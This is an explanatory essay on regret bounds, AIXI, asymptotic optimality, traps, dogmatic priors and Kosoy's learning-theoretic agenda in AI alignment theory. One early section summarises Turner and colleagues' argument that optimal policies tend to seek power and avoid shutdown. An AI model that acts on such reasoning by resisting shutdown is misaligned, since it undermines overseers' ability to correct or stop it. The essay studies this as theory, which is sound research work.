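# Regret bounds in AI alignment: between optimal policies and trained networks

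## Regret, learnability and the gap between optimal and trained policies

In the theory of machine learning, regret is the reward a well-informed benchmark would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. It measures what the agent lost by having to learn. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on that loss, stated as a function of time and the size of the problem. Researchers developed the mathematics for problems such as choosing which treatment to give the next patient in a trial. They now also use it in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Many arguments about advanced AI concern an optimal policy, meaning the best possible way of acting in a known world. The systems that companies build, however, are neural networks trained by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a very large number of weights to improve scores on training data.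 An agent with a regret bound is an intermediate case, because it starts out not knowing its world but a theorem limits how far it can fall short of the best.

### Environments, policies and rewards

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a general form of reinforcement learning in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is everything that has happened so far. An environment μ maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next observation and reward. A policy π maps a history to probabilities for the next action. Under these definitions, an action at the first step can permanently change the probabilities of later observations and rewards.

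Most of the theory works with a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial posted in May 2025, shows how to recast any environment as an MDP by treating the whole history as the state. This is of limited help because histories only get longer, so the agent never visits the same state twice and cannot collect statistics on it.

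To compare policies one has to add up reward over time. One way is to take the total over T rounds. Another is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some number γ between 0 and 1:

V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value when π acts in μ, and the factor 1 − γ keeps V between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. An optimal policy for μ maximizes V(π, μ), which generally requires knowing μ. An agent that doesn't know μ can start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and update it by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the average of V over the prior. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, is Bayes-optimal in this sense.

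### An argument that assumes optimality

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize an old conjecture that intelligent agents with almost any goal will gather resources and resist shutdown. They ask which actions in a finite MDP are optimal under most reward functions. Suppose that going right at a fork leads to a region that contains a copy of the region on the left, plus something more. If left is strictly better under some reward function, then swapping the reward of each left-hand state with that of its right-hand copy makes right strictly better. So among the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many make right strictly better as make left strictly better.

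Shutdown is the extreme case of a small region because it is one state with no exit. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while surviving keeps thousands of other outcomes open. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most reward functions, a policy that maximizes long-run average reward avoids dying immediately. "Most" here counts every rearrangement of a reward function's values equally, and they acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards this way.

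The proof compares only optimal policies, so it doesn't apply to policies that are merely good. If the two branches differ little in value, a policy can go left and lose almost nothing. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. An appendix to the paper gives a case in which the conclusion reverses. The agent has an astronomical number of actions. On the left branch, half of them lead to one end state and half to another. On the right branch, one action leads to one end state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal policy can therefore choose among three end states on the right and two on the left. A learner that tries actions at random will almost never find the two rare actions on the right, so in practice it can reach only one end state there, compared with two on the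 left.

Gradient training does not close this gap by itself. If a network learns from situations that its own behaviour produces, its data don't show the results of actions it never tries. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey of the field's theorems, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent which only optimizes against its current estimates can exploit too early and never learn the optimal policy. The updates may also fail to converge. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, corrects each estimate of future reward towards the estimate one step later. In a classic counterexample by Baird, those estimates grow without limit, although the model could represent the right answer exactly. This divergence arises when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated, and researchers have found fixes for simple linear models.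 For a large network, the usual evidence is a test score, which does not prove that the policy is optimal for any objective. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this weakens arguments like Turner's.

### Regret, worked through with two arms

Regret replaces the claim that an agent is optimal with a measure of how far it falls short:

Reg(π, μ, T) = (most reward that any policy can expect in μ over T rounds) − (reward that π can expect in μ over T rounds)

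The simplest setting for computing regret is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. There are K arms, each with a fixed average payoff that the agent does not know. An arm's gap, Δ, is how far its average payoff falls below that of the best arm. *Online Learning* (2019) shows that regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls.

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms for 10,000 rounds. The better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the worse arm with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. Each pull of the worse arm therefore loses 0.1 in expected reward, which is called its gap. An agent that chooses at random pulls the worse arm 5,000 times on average, so its expected regret is 500. The maximum expected regret is 1,000, for an agent that pulls the worse arm every round.

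If the agent tries each arm 500 times and then commits to the one with the higher average reward, the 500 pulls of the worse arm add 50 to its regret. The true difference between the arms' averages is 0.1, and the observed difference has a standard deviation of about 0.031, so the probability that the worse arm comes out ahead is only about 0.0007. The risk of committing to the worse arm adds an expected 9,000 × 0.1 × 0.0007, or about 0.6, which brings total regret to about 51.

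Suppose instead that the agent tries each arm once. There is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 probability that only the worse arm gives a reward. The arms tie half the time, and breaking ties with a coin toss adds another 0.25 to the probability of choosing the worse arm. The agent therefore commits to the worse arm with probability 0.45, and its expected regret is 0.1 + 9,998 × 0.1 × 0.45, or about 450. This is barely better than choosing an arm at random, and the regret grows in proportion to time.

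| Expected regret | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds | 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 500 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| One try each, then commit | 450 | 4,500 | 450,000 |
| 500 tries each, then commit | 51 | 57 | about 750 |

The regret in the last row also eventually grows linearly, though with a tiny slope, because a fixed number of tries leaves a fixed chance of a permanent mistake. Regret is sublinear, meaning that Reg/T tends to zero, only if the number of tries grows with T. Belomestny and colleagues let the number of tries grow roughly as T^(2/3) and prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3).

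A regret bound can be much larger than the regret itself. For 500 tries per arm, the inequality in the survey's proof gives a bound of about 4,840. This bound is vacuous for this pair of arms, because regret here cannot exceed 1,000, but it carries some information about two-armed problems in general, where regret can reach 10,000 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Online Learning* gives a bound that uses the gap, and it comes to about 308. The agent's actual regret is 51. The general bound is so loose because it has to hold for every pair of arms, including pairs whose gap is so small that the trial phase barely reveals it.

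### Guarantees with a rate

Better algorithms never commit to one arm. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's observed average, √(2 log T / n) after n tries, and always pulls the arm with the highest sum. An arm with few tries keeps a large bonus, so it eventually gets pulled again. The regret of UCB is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on √(KT) by more than a constant factor across all bandit problems. When T grows a hundredfold, √T grows tenfold and T^(2/3) about twentyfold. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) prove in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that for two arms with normally distributed rewards, exploring first and committing afterwards is necessarily suboptimal, even for an agent that knows the size of the gap.

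A bound that depends on the gap Δ can grow more slowly still. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, prove that with two arms, its regret is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³.

All of these guarantees include a rate, so anyone who knows T, K and the constants can calculate an upper bound on regret before the agent starts and check whether it is small enough to be useful.

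### Learnability, realizability and the choice of average

A bandit problem is one kind of hypothesis class, a set M of environments for which somebody proves a guarantee. The class is learnable if there is a single policy π such that

Reg(π, μ, T) / T → 0 for every μ in M.

The difficulty is that a single policy must do well in every environment of the class. For one known environment, the optimal policy has zero regret and there is nothing to learn. With discounting, the *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses a parallel definition, in which there is a policy for each γ and its shortfall in V tends to zero in every environment of the class as γ tends to 1.

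The guarantee holds only if the true environment is a member of M. This assumption is called realizability, and Leike and colleagues make it explicitly for their countable classes. It is implicit in bandit theorems that require each arm's payoffs to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. A slot machine whose odds drop after a thousand pulls lies outside that class, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is partly an attempt to state regret bounds under a weaker assumption.

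Regret also depends on how the environment is chosen. Worst-case regret is the largest value of Reg over the class, and Bayesian regret is the average of Reg over a prior. Suppose the class contains the pair of arms above and the same pair in swapped order, and an agent always pulls the first arm for 10,000 rounds. If the prior gives 99% probability to the order in which the first arm is better, the agent's Bayesian regret is 10, while its worst-case regret is 1,000.

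The two are not unrelated. Bayesian regret is a sum of nonnegative terms w(μ) · Reg(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ, so

Reg(μ) ≤ (Bayesian regret) / w(μ).

In the example this gives 10/0.01 = 1,000, which is the exact value. The tutorial uses the inequality to show that if a countable class is learnable at all, Bayes-optimal policies learn it, provided the prior gives every member nonzero weight. The bound includes the factor 1/w(μ), which can be enormous if the prior gives the environment μ very little weight.

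### Guarantees without a rate

For very large classes, theorists often prove something weaker than a rate. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider the class of all deterministic environments that a computer program could generate. Write Vₜ(π, μ) for the discounted value of π from step t onwards, given the history that the agent has itself brought about, and Vₜ(best, μ) for the highest value still attainable from there. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every μ in the class,

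Vₜ(best, μ) − Vₜ(π, μ) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of these differences over t = 1, …, n tends to zero. This weaker condition allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare.

Lattimore and Hutter consider deterministic policies and prove that none achieves the strong version under computable discounting. Their proof uses an environment where a better reward comes only after a long run of bad actions. A policy that keeps trying such runs is not optimal in an ordinary environment, and one that stops trying them never finds the reward. The weak version is attainable for geometric discounting, but not by any computable policy, because a program could predict the policy's action and reward only the other one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomized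 agent that achieves the strong version in all computable probabilistic environments if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The agent explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain.

None of these theorems bounds how long an agent takes to approach optimal behavior. Leike and colleagues prove that a form of Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so the probability of a shortfall above any given size tends to zero. An agent could behave badly for a billion steps and still satisfy the theorem. The speed of convergence is unknown, and they think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes so large.

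### The learner and the finished policy

A regret bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning. In the two-armed example, the agent with 500 tries per arm incurs 50 of its 51 points of regret while exploring. If the agent is then frozen, its expected loss is 0.00007 per round. A test of a network whose weights no longer change measures only this per-round loss, not the regret accumulated during training.

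Sublinear regret constrains finished policies only on average. If we pick one of the T rounds at random and keep the action from that round, its expected gap from optimal is Reg/T, which goes to zero as T grows. Belomestny and colleagues write that sublinear regret forces the last action's gap to zero, which is too strong. Suppose two arms differ by 0.1 in expected reward, and an agent pulls the worse one in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the better one otherwise. Its regret is only about 0.1 · log₂ T, but it never stops making the full mistake. This hardly matters with slot machines, but it matters a good deal where one wrong action can do lasting harm.

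### Traps

The tutorial on infra-Bayesianism takes its example of lasting harm from Hutter. In HeavenHell, an agent that goes left at the first step receives the best outcome at every step from then on, and an agent that goes right receives the worst. A second environment swaps the two directions. Let p be the probability that a policy goes left first. With V scaled between 0 and 1, the policy's regret is 1 − p in HeavenHell and p in the swapped version. These add up to 1, so every policy has regret of at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, however patient the agent is. Over T rounds, the total regret there is at least T/2, which is linear in T.

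Greater intelligence doesn't help here, because by the time the first observation reveals which environment the agent is in, it is too late to change the outcome. Suppose the prior gives 0.4 to HeavenHell and 0.6 to its opposite. The Bayes-optimal policy goes right and has a Bayesian regret of 0.4, the lowest possible, but its regret in HeavenHell is 1. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst-case regret to 1/2 but raises the Bayesian regret to 1/2. So this class of two deterministic environments is not learnable, even by an agent whose hypotheses include the true environment.

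Every policy in this example is asymptotically optimal, because nothing the agent does after the first step makes any difference, so its value equals the best value still attainable. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent which enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, adds that in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so much that it eventually falls into them.

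Regret theory usually assumes there are no traps. Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, roughly that the agent can always make up for its earlier mistakes, and call this assumption unavoidable for their sublinear regret bound. In MDPs with S states and A actions, any algorithm's worst-case regret after T steps is at least of order √(DSAT). The diameter D is the expected time the fastest policy takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, and a trap makes it infinite. In episodic problems, the agent returns to the start after every episode, which is reasonable for a board game but less so for an agent acting in the world.

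A learning guarantee therefore doesn't require the agent to know its environment, but it does require a class of environments that includes the true one and some protection against irreversible harm. It must also hold for an algorithm that can be run in practice, with a learning rate guarantee fast enough to matter. The guarantees that alignment researchers have proposed may bring the theory closer to the networks that gradient descent produces, or may only move the idealization from the word "optimal" into the new assumptions.

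## AIXI: an optimal agent without a learning guarantee

Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI in 2000, conjectured that it would learn to act well in every world a computer could simulate. The conjecture was false. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means only that it does best on average over its prior. Other agents learn to act well in every such world, but only by trying everything, including actions that could destroy them.

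### The prior and the choice of action

AIXI's hypothesis class contains, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program can generate, with or without randomness. A universal prior gives each of these environments a positive weight. The usual choice builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and favours simple environments:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit environment gets about one millionth and a 100-bit environment gets about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The weighted sum of all the environments is itself an environment, the mixture ξ:

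ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

AIXI is the optimal policy for ξ. At every step it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It has no separate rule for exploration, but tries something new when, on average over the remaining hypotheses, the information seems worth more than the reward it gives up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as an implicit solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

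No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no program that keeps revising its guesses about AIXI's actions is guaranteed to settle on the right ones. Such a guarantee is possible for a version of AIXI whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum.

### Best on average

A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

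V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

AIXI maximizes the left-hand side by definition, but this guarantees very little about its performance in any single environment on the right-hand side. An agent can fail completely in a 100-bit environment and lose only 8 × 10⁻³¹ from its average. The inequality from the previous section doesn't help either, because dividing the Bayesian regret by the prior weight here multiplies it by more than 10³⁰. Even before that division, the Bayesian regret isn't small, because the class includes HeavenHell and its mirror image, and no agent can learn both.

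Solomonoff's theory gives a guarantee for prediction. If a program generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. This guarantee only partly carries over to AIXI, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but its estimates for actions it never takes can stay wrong forever.

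### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable probabilistic environments, meaning that its average shortfall tends to zero. Orseau refuted this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. According to Lattimore and Hutter's summary of the proof, AIXI and any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class of environments eventually stop exploring.

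*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an agent with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the reward staying at 0 forever and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i ≥ 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the safe action has value 0.5, and one unrewarded step beforehand reduces this to 0.45.

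At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that the risky action already pays. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores. Suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that this action will ever pay is then 1/103, and another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. From then on the agent always takes the safe action. If the risky action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent goes on earning 1/2 forever when it could earn 1.

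It is debatable whether this is a defect. The abstract of Orseau's follow-up paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), calls the behaviour suboptimal in a certain sense but still the most rational one. The agent in the example is right to stop, given its prior.

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility results, described in the previous section, also apply to AIXI because its policy is deterministic. In their proof for strong asymptotic optimality, the shortfall stays at 1/4 or more in some environment. They also show that some discount functions rule out even weak asymptotic optimality. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. Properly testing an unfamiliar option then takes a fixed fraction of the agent's life so far, and no deterministic policy, computable or not, is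 weakly optimal in every environment.

### The dogmatic prior

If AIXI stops exploring, whatever it hasn't found out by then depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage a prior can do. Take any computable policy π, such as always pulling the first arm of a slot machine. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 forever. Because π is computable, ν already belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. The dogmatic prior only gives it more weight:

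ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Every environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior. (The weights sum to less than 1, which Leike and Hutter's definition allows.)

While the agent follows π, the environments ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the posterior probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Following π is worth V(π, ξ) under either hypothesis. Any other action is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that deviating leads to permanent punishment, and the expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099.

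This prior can keep AIXI on the worse of the two arms from the previous section for all 10,000 rounds, which gives the maximum regret of 1,000. Leike and Hutter also describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does too, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that maximizes only the next reward still succeeds at predicting sequences under any universal prior, because predictions about later rewards don't affect its choices. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally in MDPs without traps if their horizon grows without limit.

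It is hard to rule out such a prior on the grounds that nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but it is unclear what makes a prior natural. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a dogmatic prior corresponds to an odd choice of language. One could require that the language be able to simulate a standard one with a short translator, but the dogmatic language meets this requirement. Its translator needs at most about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A change of that size adds only a constant to the error bound in Solomonoff prediction, but it can determine every action AIXI takes.

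The construction shows that no theorem can guarantee good behaviour for every universal prior, but not that AIXI with an ordinary prior would behave this badly. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to classes that don't contain the mixture itself by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviations from π.

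AIXI's other optimality properties don't guarantee that it learns either. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments, because for any two different policies, some environment rewards one and punishes the other from the point where they first differ. AIXI also gets the top score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, but this measure is just V(π, ξ), and under a suitable prior a policy that does nothing scores almost as high.

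### Thompson sampling as a repair

The usual fix is to make the agent explore more than it would by acting optimally under its prior. In the general version of Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues studied, the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one for one effective horizon, the time until the remaining discounted reward is negligible. Then it draws again.

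Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the agent samples an environment other than the punishing one about once in a hundred draws. Once such a draw leads it to deviate from π and it collects a reward, that reward permanently rules out the punishing environment. Similarly, in the general case, the posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps sampling it. If the agent would expect more reward in a false environment, it eventually samples that one too and learns that the expectation was wrong.

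As the previous section mentioned, this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. In symbols, for every environment μ in a countable hypothesis class,

E[Vₜ(best, μ) − Vₜ(π, μ)] → 0 as t → ∞.

The expectation averages over chance in both the agent and the environment, so a 1% risk of a shortfall of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the expected shortfall. In an example from the paper, the agent has a good routine and a two-step detour that may become worthwhile after some unknown step k. The detour may always have become worthwhile since the last check, so the agent keeps checking and loses a little each time.

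The same example shows why the theorem gives no rate. For any number of steps T, the class contains an environment where the detour opens only after T. Until then, the agent observes what it would if the detour never opened. So no deadline can hold for the whole class.

The theorem doesn't require recoverability, which Leike and colleagues assume only for their sublinear regret bound. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the agent's expected value from step t onward approaches what it would have been had the agent acted optimally from the start.

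An environment can fail to be recoverable even when every mistake can be undone. Suppose a mistake takes ten unrewarded steps to undo. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps make up 65% of the value of a steady income, however old the agent is, so the environment isn't recoverable. If the agent's horizon grows with age, the ten steps' share of the value becomes negligible. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest discount functions under which the horizon grows, but more slowly than time.

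More exploration can also reduce reward. They describe a bandit with n + 1 arms in which one known arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown arm gives 1 and the others give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with a sufficiently short horizon always takes the known arm. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it gets 0.001 less per round than the best arm would give. Thompson sampling pulls about 500 arms with no reward before it finds the best one, and its total reward overtakes the Bayes-optimal agent's only after about 500,000 rounds.

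### The price of trying everything

Trying a worthless arm wastes one round, but some experiments can destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of the previous section's point that asymptotically optimal agents eventually fall into traps. They assume that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever. Then, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that nothing it could do would have any real chance of destroying it.

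The proof starts with a course of action that the agent has tried only finitely many times, say seven. Consider an environment identical to the true one, except that the eighth attempt brings maximum reward forever. This environment is computable and consistent with everything the agent has seen. If the agent never makes the eighth attempt, it will always fall short of the optimal reward in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps arising. If each attempt at something dangerous carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%.

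A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues also apply their conclusion to Thompson sampling, which they count as weakly optimal. But Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean and left open whether it is weakly optimal, so the weaker version doesn't cover Thompson sampling without further work.

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. It also assumes the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including ones where the eighth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. An agent that never jumps cannot rule out that it is in such an environment.

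This makes AIXI's failure easier to defend, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great. But an agent with a dogmatic prior stops for the same reason, and Bayes-optimality doesn't distinguish sensible caution from groundless fear. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

### Agents that model each other

All of these theorems assume realizability. AIXI's class is enormous, but it doesn't include a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable. Game theorists say that an agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the other agents' actual policies. In a classic result on infinitely repeated games, Bayes-optimal players whose priors contain a grain of truth converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.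 The hard part is finding a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about such an opponent is another policy of the same kind, so the class contains a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

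Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may consult the same oracle, so it could query which output it is more likely to give and then give the other one. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this example, it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and neither output is more likely.

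With such an oracle, one class can contain all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that class. The oracle isn't computable, but a program can produce preliminary answers that converge to the oracle's answers after an unknown time. Even with a grain of truth, Bayes-optimal agents may never learn an unknown environment, because they may avoid risky actions forever. If all the agents use Thompson sampling instead, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

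This solution is weak because it requires all the agents to share one oracle. More than one reflective oracle exists, and they can disagree. Suppose two programs each query an oracle about whether the other is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output the answer. One reflective oracle makes both output 1, and another makes both output 0. If each program uses a different one of these oracles, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, and each wrongly predicts that the other's output will match its own. Sharing an oracle in effect coordinates the agents before they meet, but the original problem was how an agent could learn to predict a stranger.

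Work from 2025 and 2026 extends this theory without removing its main limits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs reflective oracles for programs with any finite number of possible outputs, where the original construction allowed two. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of universal agents that learn alongside one another, and still lists the dogmatic prior as an obstacle and Thompson sampling as a remedy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI from rewards to other utility functions and proves that an optimal policy exists, but notes that convergence guarantees are hard to prove in such a broad setting.

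*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the result closest to practice. Earlier universal agents all reason about models of their environment, but Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, learns directly which actions lead to high reward, as many practical methods do. It predicts its future reward for each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a small probability τ. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε > 0. The proof assumes that AIQI's predictors include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on how AIQI behaves. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, and Kim and Lee solve it with a reflective oracle.

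The theorem gives no rate, and AIQI's random exploration never stops. With two actions and τ = 1%, AIQI takes each action with probability at least 0.5% at every step, whatever it has learned. If some sequence of three actions is fatal, the chance that AIQI carries it out starting from any given step is at least one in eight million.

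## Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy starts from AIXI and asks what it lacks. Her learning-theoretic agenda, first described in 2018, aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, including those with limited computing power. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out five problems and eighteen research directions. Readers often mistake one of these directions, infra-Bayesianism, for the whole programme.

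### Alignment as a theorem about learning

Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that if the reward represents what people want, a regret bound also limits how far the agent falls short of what they want. This link is not trivial, because the agent may never see the true reward and may have to infer it from what people do or tell it. The theorem then has to cover that inference too.

Such a theorem can also show that a plan would take too long. Suppose an assistant learns a user's preferences from the user's choices, and its regret after T choices is at most 10√T. The bound guarantees an average loss of 0.01 or less only after a million choices. At one choice a minute, day and night, that takes almost two years.

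Kosoy compares her aim with cryptography. Engineers can learn from a protocol's security proof which assumptions they have to check, even though the proof doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She doubts that experiments can replace a theory, because without one it is hard to know whether a result will hold in a larger system or a new setting. She also expects the theory to help people who never calculate anything with it, the way concepts like heat and entropy help people who design engines.

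### Why a good average is not enough

Kosoy asks for a frequentist guarantee, which here means that the agent approaches optimal behaviour in every environment of its class, rather than being optimal on average, as AIXI is.

Her main reason rests on her definition of learning, under which an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A guarantee for each environment therefore determines which facts the agent can learn and how much data it needs. An average over environments can hide a complete failure to learn, as with the agent in the first section that always pulls the first arm.

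Kosoy also points out that we live in only one universe, so an agent's success in imagined ones gives little reassurance. Her third reason is that natural selection shaped humans to gather berries and run away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligence comes with some guarantee across environments. This argument seems weaker than the others. Selection among many brains may have produced a prior that happens to suit our universe, where the same physics governs berries and rockets. That would explain human success without any guarantee about other universes.

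### What current algorithms can learn

Limiting the running time of the programs in AIXI's prior makes the agent computable but usually still far too slow. For some much smaller classes of environments, known algorithms approach Bayes-optimal performance in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. These classes include MDPs with few states and MDPs that depend linearly on known features. Kosoy finds them inadequate because they exclude traps, usually involve no preference for simple hypotheses, and are too limited to describe the real world.

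A robot on a 100-by-100 grid illustrates the missing preference for simplicity. If the command "right" moves the robot one square to the right everywhere, a person can guess the rule after a few tries. An algorithm that treats the grid as an arbitrary table of states has to learn the effect of "right" separately for each of the 10,000 squares.

Such an algorithm cannot handle larger worlds. Twenty objects with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states, so an agent that visited a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to see each one once.

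### Planning with traps

Traps make planning harder, as well as ruling out learning in cases like HeavenHell. Kosoy reports that when a class contains traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, including when the class has only a few deterministic hypotheses with few states each. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

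An example shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent walks past a row of switches, sets each one up or down, and cannot go back. Each hypothesis lists three settings, such as switch 2 up, switch 5 down and switch 9 up. If the hypothesis is true, any one of its three settings takes the agent to a place of permanent reward. If the agent reaches the end of the row without making any of them, it falls into a pit and stays there.

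If all the hypotheses are equally likely, a patient agent should choose the switch settings that satisfy as many of them as possible. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ possible settings, and a random one satisfies 7/8 of the hypotheses on average. Even if some setting satisfies all of them, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find one that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8, unless P = NP.

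The problem would be easy if the pit led back to the first switch, because the agent could set every switch up on the first pass and down on the second. One of the two passes would succeed whichever hypothesis was true. With two or three hypotheses, planning is easy even if the pit doesn't lead back, because a computer can work through every combination of position and remaining hypotheses. The "small number" in Kosoy's statement must therefore grow with the problem, though no faster than a polynomial.

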